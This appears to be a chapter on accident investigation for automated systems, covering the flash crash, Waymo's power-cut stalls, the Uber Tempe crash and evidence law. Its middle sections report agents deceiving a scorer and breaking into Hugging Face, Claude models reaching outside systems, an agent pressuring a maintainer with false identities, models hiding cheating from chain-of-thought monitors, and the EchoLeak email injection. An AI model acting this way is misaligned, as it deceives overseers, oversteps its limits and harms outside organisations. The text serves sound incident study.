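*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports that at 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was designed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

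High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed some of the selling at first, then began rapidly trading contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Under the 9% rule, that extra volume would require selling about 2,400 more contracts in the next minute, although almost none of it came from buyers who meant to keep what they bought.

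At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The price steadied and began to recover. But trouble continued in individual shares and funds, where over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 p.m. levels.

Investigators had excellent trading records. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used data showing the accounts involved in every E-Mini trade, the time of each trade to the second, and the order of trades within each second. It concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at a price before slower traders could reach them. The regulators based their account of the trigger partly on an early version of this work, so the two accounts are not independent.

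The exchange, CME, disputed the importance of the fund's order. In a response that Misunderstood Finance (2010) quotes, CME said the order was only 1.3% of the day's volume, and less than 9% of the volume during the time it was being carried out. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), in the statement *Crash Cart*, saw no single culprit. Other analysts blamed delayed price data, currency movements or a large purchase of options.

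CME's percentages may understate the order's effect, because much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Mother Jones (2010) quotes a more useful comparison from the regulators' report. During the fall, investors who wanted to reduce their positions sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors who wanted to increase theirs bought. The fund's program alone sold about 35,000. But subtracting one number from the other doesn't show what would have happened without the order, because the other traders would have faced different prices and acted differently, and nobody can rerun the market to see how.

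The owners could read these programs' rules, so the inner gap was small. The outer gap remains despite trade-by-trade records. Kirilenko and colleagues could not even estimate how much high-frequency trading cost the traditional market makers, because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after the first results came out.

### Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had designed the confirmation procedure early in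 its deployment and said it was now adapting the procedure to the size of its fleet.

A rough calculation shows why fleet size matters. The city later learned that 829 Waymo cars had been operating in the area. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff can answer 20 requests a minute and each car asks once an hour. The fleet then makes about 14 requests a minute, and waits are short. If each car asks every half hour, the rate rises to about 28. A queue builds until about 230 cars are standing still, at which point the other 600 make only 20 requests a minute and the staff can keep up. A fleet of 400 cars asking every half hour would make only about 13 requests a minute, so no such queue would form.

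The calculation still doesn't account for cars blocking each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that this was happening with some robotaxis, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is hard to do with a system that treats each car as independent.

The city's figures come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone retrieving it. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car held up one ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on the line,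 mostly on hold. Waymo says it suspended service at 5:55 p.m., but reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m.

Koopman, the safety specialist who criticised the RAND mileage report, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account broadly fits that view. Its director of product, Chinmay Jain, told city supervisors that the cars coped at first and that requests for remote help mounted by evening, The Voice of San Francisco reports. But firefighters met a Waymo car blocking traffic near the failed substation at about 2:20 p.m., so an evening backlog doesn't explain every case.

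At a state hearing in January 2026, a Waymo representative spoke only of a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo later disclosed the totals but claimed confidentiality for the details, so the city doesn't know where each car stopped or for how long. The city also can't separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Its staff were busy with the emergency, and it believes they recorded too few of the incidents.

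ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo can now send instructions to its whole fleet during a regional power cut, so cars don't need to request help at dark traffic signals. This addresses one source of simultaneous requests, but Waymo cars also had trouble on 4 July 2026, in heavy traffic and crowds during a fireworks show. More than 30 got stuck in the event's only parking area, and others stopped in traffic lanes, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Waymo said it had served other large events successfully.

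### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The programs in the crash and the power cut affected one another through prices and traffic. Language models can also affect one another by exchanging messages. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a model that takes a series of actions through tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task.

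METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out an investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on tests from the ExploitGym benchmark. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a program by exploiting one specified flaw. This was impossible in an estimated 30–40% of the programs, which the benchmark's developers had not intended.

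OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they fetched software from a shared store that did not separate its users. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Part of this growth came from further batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, rather than from the behaviour spreading between agents.

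The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without using the specified flaw. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for not using the flaw. OpenAI's scorer did not check how they got the answer, so they could have passed by submitting it. Instead, hundreds of agents looked for ways to deceive the scorer. They turned to Hugging Face mainly hoping to find records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked.

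About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had used the message board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined in. METR based its account of their reasons on the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before it acts. Agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task, but went ahead because it would help the group's research and because they tended to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and one researcher suggested this might explain why they accepted requests from other agents. Investigating this was outside METR's scope.

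Testing one agent at a time might have revealed the tendency to cheat, but not what a group could achieve by cheating. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone, but cautions that nobody can tell how hard some of these were without further experiments. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one research model, so their shared tendencies could have large effects once the copies were in contact.

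OpenAI had better evidence for a forecast in its own records. It has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards in training in May. On 4 July their activity took down the shared store, and OpenAI replaced it, erasing the messages. OpenAI restarted the experiments on 7 July, and agents were communicating again by the next day.

METR obtained about 1,300 transcripts, which it estimates cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, but it still doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. OpenAI had deactivated the research model, so METR could not question it or run it again. The transcripts were also too long for people to read in the six days available, so METR gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but is not confident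 it would have detected them. The account of how the agents communicated is therefore better supported than the account of why they joined, because the latter also depends on how faithfully the agents' written reasoning reflected the causes of their actions.

### Are such accidents unavoidable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, problems spread quickly and there is little slack for stopping them. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent. He also warned that added safety devices can create new interactions.

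Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that seemed to fit this description but rarely had serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed the good records to staff who trained constantly, checked one another's work, attended to small failures, and let whoever was closest to a problem make the decision. The political scientist Scott Sagan later compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a history of near-accidents in America's nuclear forces that supported Perrow's theory more than the Berkeley group's.

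The flash crash fits Perrow's description well because unrelated programs interacted within seconds across linked markets. But the exchange could loosen the coupling with a five-second pause, without knowing what had caused the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of such pauses. Tight coupling is partly a design choice, much as the buildings' simultaneous responses were in the invented market.

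The power cut gives the high-reliability researchers a stronger case. Waymo could have compared the number of requests its full fleet might make with the number its staff could answer. It also had a small failure to learn from in June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times during another city emergency without getting an effective response.

The interactions through OpenAI's shared store were the unplanned kind Perrow described, but the coupling was loose. More than two days passed between the first message on the main board and the first successful step in the attack. Anyone watching the store would have had time to intervene, and the July outage was a reason to watch it.

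However, high-reliability methods may be harder to apply to copies of a model. These methods rely partly on colleagues noticing one another's mistakes, and copies are likely to miss the same ones. Waymo's new ability to instruct every car at once has a similar weakness, since a mistaken instruction would reach every car.

These cases don't establish that the accidents were unavoidable, but they don't refute Perrow either. He claimed only that people will eventually miss some dangerous interaction, which is compatible with even a long safe period. His two properties are still useful to a forecaster, who can look for shared resources and for places where demand could exceed the time or staff available to respond. Similarly, San Francisco has asked the state to require companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, test them with public agencies, and revise them as the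 fleets grow.

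## Recording and securing the evidence

An accident investigator can use only the evidence that somebody kept, and only if the people who kept it allow access or the law compels them to.

### What to keep

The table lists the main records for a learned model and what each allows.

| Record | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact parameters, with a version label | Run the model that was in use, instead of a later one |
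| Inputs, such as instructions, documents and sensor readings | See what information the model had, and supply it again |
| Outputs, including any chain of thought | Establish what the model produced, and in what order |
| Tool calls and the tools' replies | Separate what an agent attempted from what actually happened |
| Random seeds and other settings | Repeat the random choices the program made |
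| Surrounding software and its change log | Check whether a filter, a standing instruction or a recent update contributed |
| Internal activations, the numbers a network's units produce | Study the internal representations directly |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) links records like these to the causes they can reveal. It divides causes into faults in how developers built the agent, circumstances such as a malicious web page, and errors in how the agent handled the task.

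Ezell and colleagues' main example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues can't tell from the public information whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for the user's request or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning. To check the fix, they would also need the change log for Copilot's defences.

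An agent's own log can leave out part of what happened. Screenshots of an agent's browser, for example, may not show whether the agent or its user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend recording the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after use.

Activations take up far more space than text. Suppose, with invented figures, that a language model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 numbers per word, stored in two bytes each. That is 2 megabytes per word, or 2 terabytes for a session of a million words, while the text itself would take only a few megabytes. An investigator can usually manage without stored activations if the parameters and the complete text survive. Feeding the recorded text back through the model recomputes the activations almost exactly, because the model doesn't have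 to generate the words again. In a self-driving car, the camera images take up most of the space, and they can't be recomputed.

Records also need protection from the agents they describe. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the examined transcripts were spoofed. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and checking it against the logs of the systems the agent contacted. His company has a commercial interest in security monitoring, but the advice is sound, because a server log that the agent can't alter is independent evidence of what reached that server.

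### Why an identical rerun can give a different result

Even with every setting fixed, a rerun may differ from the original. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. An operator can save the seed so that a computer can repeat those choices, or turn the randomness off so that the model always takes the highest-scoring word. Outputs can still vary because computers round numbers.

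Rounding makes the order of addition matter. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has the same result. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010:

$$(1000+4)+4 \rightarrow 1000 \qquad 1000+(4+4) \rightarrow 1010$$

Real computers keep more digits, but a network performs very long sums. Companies that run language models process several customers' requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the computer splits these sums, and so the order in which it adds the numbers. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other customers were using the service at the time.

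Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). With the randomness turned off, it gave a model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City". The lab then rewrote three of the model's operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The better version of this fix slowed one test from 26 seconds to 42.

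An earlier explanation was that processors working in parallel finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order in which their results are added. In the post quoted by Willison (2025), the lab argues that a language model's usual calculation rarely involves such additions, and that changing batch sizes are the main cause.

A changed word matters more in an agent's session than in an answer about a birthplace. The session may run to hundreds of thousands of words, and one changed word near the start can lead to a different command, a different reply from a tool and a different outcome. Failing to reproduce an accident in a rerun therefore doesn't show that the log is wrong or that the accident was a fluke. Participants at a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named the difficulty of reproducing failures as an obstacle to forensic work, according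 to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. An operator can reduce this difficulty by using the slower software wherever a failure would be serious. Otherwise an exact rerun may require a record of the batch size at every step, which an ordinary log of one customer's session doesn't contain.

### Recorders for cars, robots and agents

Most new cars carry an event data recorder, which saves readings such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. American rules long required these recorders to save five seconds of speed data before the impact, at two readings a second. In December 2024 the road-safety regulator adopted a rule extending this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. The recorder was designed for human drivers, and speed and braking data don't show whether a person or a program applied the brakes.

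United Nations Regulation 157, which covers cars that can keep themselves in lane on motorways, requires a data storage system for automated driving. The storage system makes a time-stamped entry, including the software version, when the automated system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. It must hold at least 2,500 entries, which the regulation equates with about six months of use.

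If such a car hit a cyclist, the event data recorder would show when it braked and the UN system would show that the software was driving. Neither would show whether the software had detected the cyclist. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a recorder for this kind of evidence in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). Their device, modelled on the aircraft flight recorder, would continuously store a robot's sensor readings and relevant internal states, including its decisions.

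IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard that the engineering body IEEE published in 2021, rates a system's transparency from 0 to 5, separately for each group that needs it, including accident investigators. The lower grades for investigators cover records of the system's inputs and outputs. The higher grades also require the system's decisions and the reasons for them.

Reasons are hard to record when a learned model makes the decision. BCOOLER, the cooling controller, could have saved its predicted power use for every combination of settings it considered, which would have explained why its search program chose one of them. But the network that made the predictions contained no list of reasons for them that could be recorded.

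A language-model agent's chain of thought looks like a record of the reasoning behind its actions, and Ezell and colleagues include it among the records to keep. They also warn that it can differ from the reasoning that produced an action. In one experiment they cite, penalising a model for writing about cheating could lead it to hide the cheating. An investigator should therefore find out how the developer trained a model before relying on its chain of thought. Their framework for agents covers more than vehicle recorders do, but it is a proposal, and no regulator requires the full set of records it describes.

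### What European law requires, and when

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and the safety of essential services, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system in use. The article lists specific minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It doesn't mention saving parameters, seeds or activations. Other articles require companies that supply or use a high-risk system to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

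Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The supplier must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system was involved or reasonably likely to have been, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The supplier must also investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect later study of the causes. The supplier of a controller that is retrained daily, like BCOOLER, must therefore save a copy at once.

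Both articles were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems in the chapter that contains Article 12. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Article 73 is in another chapter, but it concerns only high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before those dates.

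Many of the systems discussed so far would fall outside both articles even then. The EU regulates cars mainly through its vehicle-approval rules, and the controller of a shopping complex's cooling plant would probably not count as high-risk. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues noted that a draft code for these developers called for "root cause analysis", but that the EU had not described how to do one.

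California's law on frontier AI models, in force since January 2026, also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if somebody dies or is injured. If agents broke into a company's servers, the developer might therefore not have to report it.

Records can also expire before anyone knows they are needed. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage entirely. According to TechRadar, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model, so a 30-day log would have expired in both cases.

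Keeping everything for years would expose users' private conversations to theft and misuse. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing records longer when an accident is more likely or would do more harm, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. This is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on the developer knowing in advance which uses are dangerous.

### How Anthropic overlooked an incident

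Even a company that has kept its records may fail to find an incident in them. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic searched its records of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had given them one.

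That search covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, the company used AI agents to search them. The agents missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff noticed the set in August, while gathering records for METR, the organisation that had investigated OpenAI's agents. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

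The incident was therefore at least six months old when Anthropic found it, and a company that deleted its logs as soon as the European minimum retention period ended could have lost the evidence. The discovery also shows that an outside investigation can help regardless of the investigators' skill, because preparing the records for METR exposed a gap that Anthropic's own search had left.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million (about 1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

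Finding all four again is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose the search has a probability r of catching any given incident. The chance of catching four out of four is r⁴, and this stays above 5% as long as

$$r > 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.47$$

A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four known incidents about 6% of the time. This calculation treats the four as a random sample, but Anthropic already knew about them and could have designed the search with them in mind. A better test would be to plant transcripts of invented incidents among the real transcripts. If the search found all 60 planted transcripts, the 3/n rule would put its miss rate below 5%, though only for incidents similar to those planted.

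Using Claude to review Claude's transcripts adds another uncertainty. In a separate test, Anthropic found that monitors reading a model's chain of thought after the event would have missed the most serious of the first three incidents, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. Guidance from three American agencies in October 2026 recommends that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them.

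Information about incidents can also be lost between organisations. The public databases draw largely on news reports and voluntary submissions, which seldom include logs. Ezell and colleagues describe two accidents involving the same automated vehicle, one with unexpected braking and one with a misread stop sign. A database could file both as collisions with similar causes. Estimates of the number of incidents vary widely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. A TechRadar writer counts roughly 30 incidents disclosed by four companies between July and October 2026, and probably more than 80 in all. The two counts use different definitions, and neither gives a rate.

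Near-misses are even easier to lose. In July tests by AISI, the British institute, agents took unauthorised actions on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person in charge, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, so a system that reports only injuries or damage would have left this incident out. The article proposes a common format for recording such cases, covering the agent's assignment, the limit it crossed, the evidence and the effects.

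### Who can demand the evidence

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, can gather evidence without a company's consent. Federal law lets its staff enter an accident site, examine and test wreckage, and inspect records. The board can also subpoena documents and testimony, and courts can enforce the subpoenas.

The board still needs the manufacturers' knowledge, and gets it through the party system. It invites organisations whose products or staff were involved to join the fact-finding as parties. They send technical experts, who work under the board's direction, and may not send lawyers or insurers. The board writes the analysis and decides the probable cause without the parties. In April 2018 it removed Tesla as a party to the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had released information about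 the crash before the board had checked it.

However, parties have a stake in the result. *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a RAND study the board commissioned, warned that parties facing expensive lawsuits may not be reliable helpers in complex cases. Relying on them is safer when the board has enough expertise to check what they provide. That will be difficult with a large learned model, because the developer may hold the only copy and employ most of the people who know how to run it.

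Britain plans a similar arrangement for driverless vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who can enter premises and require people to hand over information and equipment. Under the Act, their purpose is to identify and reduce risks, not to assign blame. The government has aimed to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027. Neither the British inspectors nor the NTSB would investigate a case where an agent broke into a company's servers.

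Outsiders have had to negotiate for access to the evidence from accidents of that kind. METR spent six days at OpenAI and could examine only activity from 7 to 13 July. Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for its four incidents. METR may see transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred, and employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but the agreement initially runs for eight weeks and either side can refuse to extend it.

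METR published a report on 5 November 2026 about how fast Anthropic's AI research was speeding up. The report was separate from the investigation of the incidents, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out, but it shows how much the terms of access matter. METR had about 11 weeks and what it called "unprecedented access to internal data". However, Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than they should need to.

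Access still showed outsiders something they could not have learned otherwise. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration".

In their guidance of October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA introduced the term *control incident* for significant uninstructed actions by an agent that break the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies ask operators to preserve the parameters, intermediate versions of the model, test environments, network logs and the actions that safeguards rejected, as far as an investigation needs them. Logs should be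 time-stamped and hard to tamper with. Operators should notify the affected organisations and share transcripts with them.

The guidance is voluntary and gives investigators no right of entry. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review still expect it to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which could influence contracts and insurance.

The definition treats an action as instructed if an attacker caused it, for instance by hiding commands in an email, so EchoLeak would not count as a control incident. But an operator may need a full investigation to find out whether an attacker was involved, so it would be unwise to wait for the answer before preserving the evidence.

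### Should independent investigation be compulsory?

METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, METR also wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In the Hugging Face case, the research model could not be rerun because OpenAI had deactivated it. A legal duty to preserve models after a serious incident would prevent this in future.

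Company investigations can be candid. Anthropic published its fourth incident and admitted that its first account had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. But a company chooses which incidents to investigate, how far to go and what to publish, and it has reasons to stop early. METR takes no payment from the companies, but they give it access to models and free use of them, and it needs their cooperation for future work. A body with statutory powers would not depend on that cooperation.

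The companies' main objection is that they need to keep some information secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others develop AI faster. These are reasons to limit publication, but weaker reasons to keep the evidence from an investigator. The NTSB can examine trade secrets without publishing them. A public report could also state what kind of evidence was redacted and which conclusions depended on it.

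Security is a more serious difficulty, because transcripts may contain passwords, personal data and attack methods that work, and stolen parameters can't be recovered. Outside investigators are targets too. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Ezell and colleagues recommend that investigators work on the developer's premises, or through a restricted connection that lets them study a model without taking a copy. Both methods reduce the risk of theft but leave the developer in control of the equipment, so an investigator would need a way to confirm that the model provided is the one that ran. The developer could lodge a cryptographic fingerprint of each version with an outside body before using it. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and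 any change to the parameters would almost certainly change it.

Because investigations are expensive, it makes sense to investigate a few incidents thoroughly. Nobody can read 481 million transcripts, and even the NTSB investigates only a small fraction of road crashes. A sensible rule would require an independent investigation when an agent seriously harms someone outside the company or breaks into outside systems, and only a short standard report for near-misses. The threshold should depend on what happened, because the cause will often be unknown when someone has to decide whether to investigate.

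Compulsory powers would also help organisations that use a model but don't own it. Their contracts may not cover cooperation with forensic investigators, as The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns. A hospital or a bank could have a complete log of its own systems and still be unable to obtain the model's version, its settings or the instructions the vendor added to every request.

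## Reconstructing an accident from recorded inputs and outputs

In two road accidents, investigators obtained detailed logs and worked out most of what happened without examining the inside of any network. Both cars ran software built in stages. One stage finds and labels the objects around the car, another predicts where they will go, and a third plans the car's path and speed. Each stage passes readable results to the next, so a log of these results can show where a mistake began and how the later stages handled it.

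### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the labels and predictions that the software produced for the woman as the car approached:

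| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
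| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors picked her up about 350 feet away and tracked her until the crash, but the software failed to predict that she would cross because of two rules. First, the prediction stage combined an object's past positions with a goal that depended on its label. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, but it gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Second, whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Calculating a speed takes at least two positions, so after each change the software treated the woman as a new object that didn't seem to be moving.

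When a label lasted long enough for the software to calculate a speed, the software assumed a goal for her and predicted that she would move along the road instead of across it. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept labelling that person as a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the software determined that the maximum permitted braking would not prevent the collision, so it sounded an alert and began only a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel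 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

The recorded speeds make it possible to estimate what the delay cost. The car covered about 22 metres in its last 1.2 seconds. Uber let the braking force build up by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. If braking had begun at once, the car would have taken about 1.23 seconds to cover the same distance, and its speed at the end would have been

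$$v = v_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}jt^2 = 19.3 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 5 \times 1.23^2 \approx 15.5 \text{ metres per second}$$

or about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the build-up limit to 20. With that limit and no delay, the speed at impact would have been about 23 mph. These are rough figures that ignore any lag in the brakes, but they suggest that removing the delay would have achieved little unless Uber also let the brakes act faster.

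The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off during self-driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not give one system's commands priority over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, provided better evidence by driving a standard car of the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

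The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. Her phone was streaming a television show. A camera in the car showed her looking down 23 times in the last three minutes, including from about six seconds before the impact until one second before it.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency; the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

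### Why the labels were wrong

The Tempe log shows what followed from each label, but not why the classifier produced it. The board's report gives two accounts. Its factual section attributes the missing pedestrian label to the absence of a crosswalk, because Uber's design did not account for jaywalkers. Its analysis treats the system's inability to predict jaywalking as a separate limitation and notes that identifying objects is hard for any such system. The rules described elsewhere in the report fit the second account better, because crosswalks affected the goals the software assigned, not the labels.

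The difficulty of the task doesn't explain why the label changed from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle". Perhaps the bicycle hid the woman's outline, or the training data included few people pushing bicycles. The report includes no test of either possibility.

The labels also came only from Uber. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* shows that investigators built the timeline from a data summary and a playback that Uber supplied, and that the investigating group included one senior employee from Uber and one from Volvo. Investigators could check the car's speed against Volvo's recorders, but those recorders held no labels.

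None of the board's recommendations depended on knowing why the classifier failed. It asked the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to require companies testing such cars to submit safety assessments, and asked Arizona to make them apply for permission. It asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. Uber's changes mostly worked around the classifier. The software now kept an object's past positions when its label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked even when that could only make a collision less severe. Uber also kept Volvo's braking system on and put a second operator back in the car.

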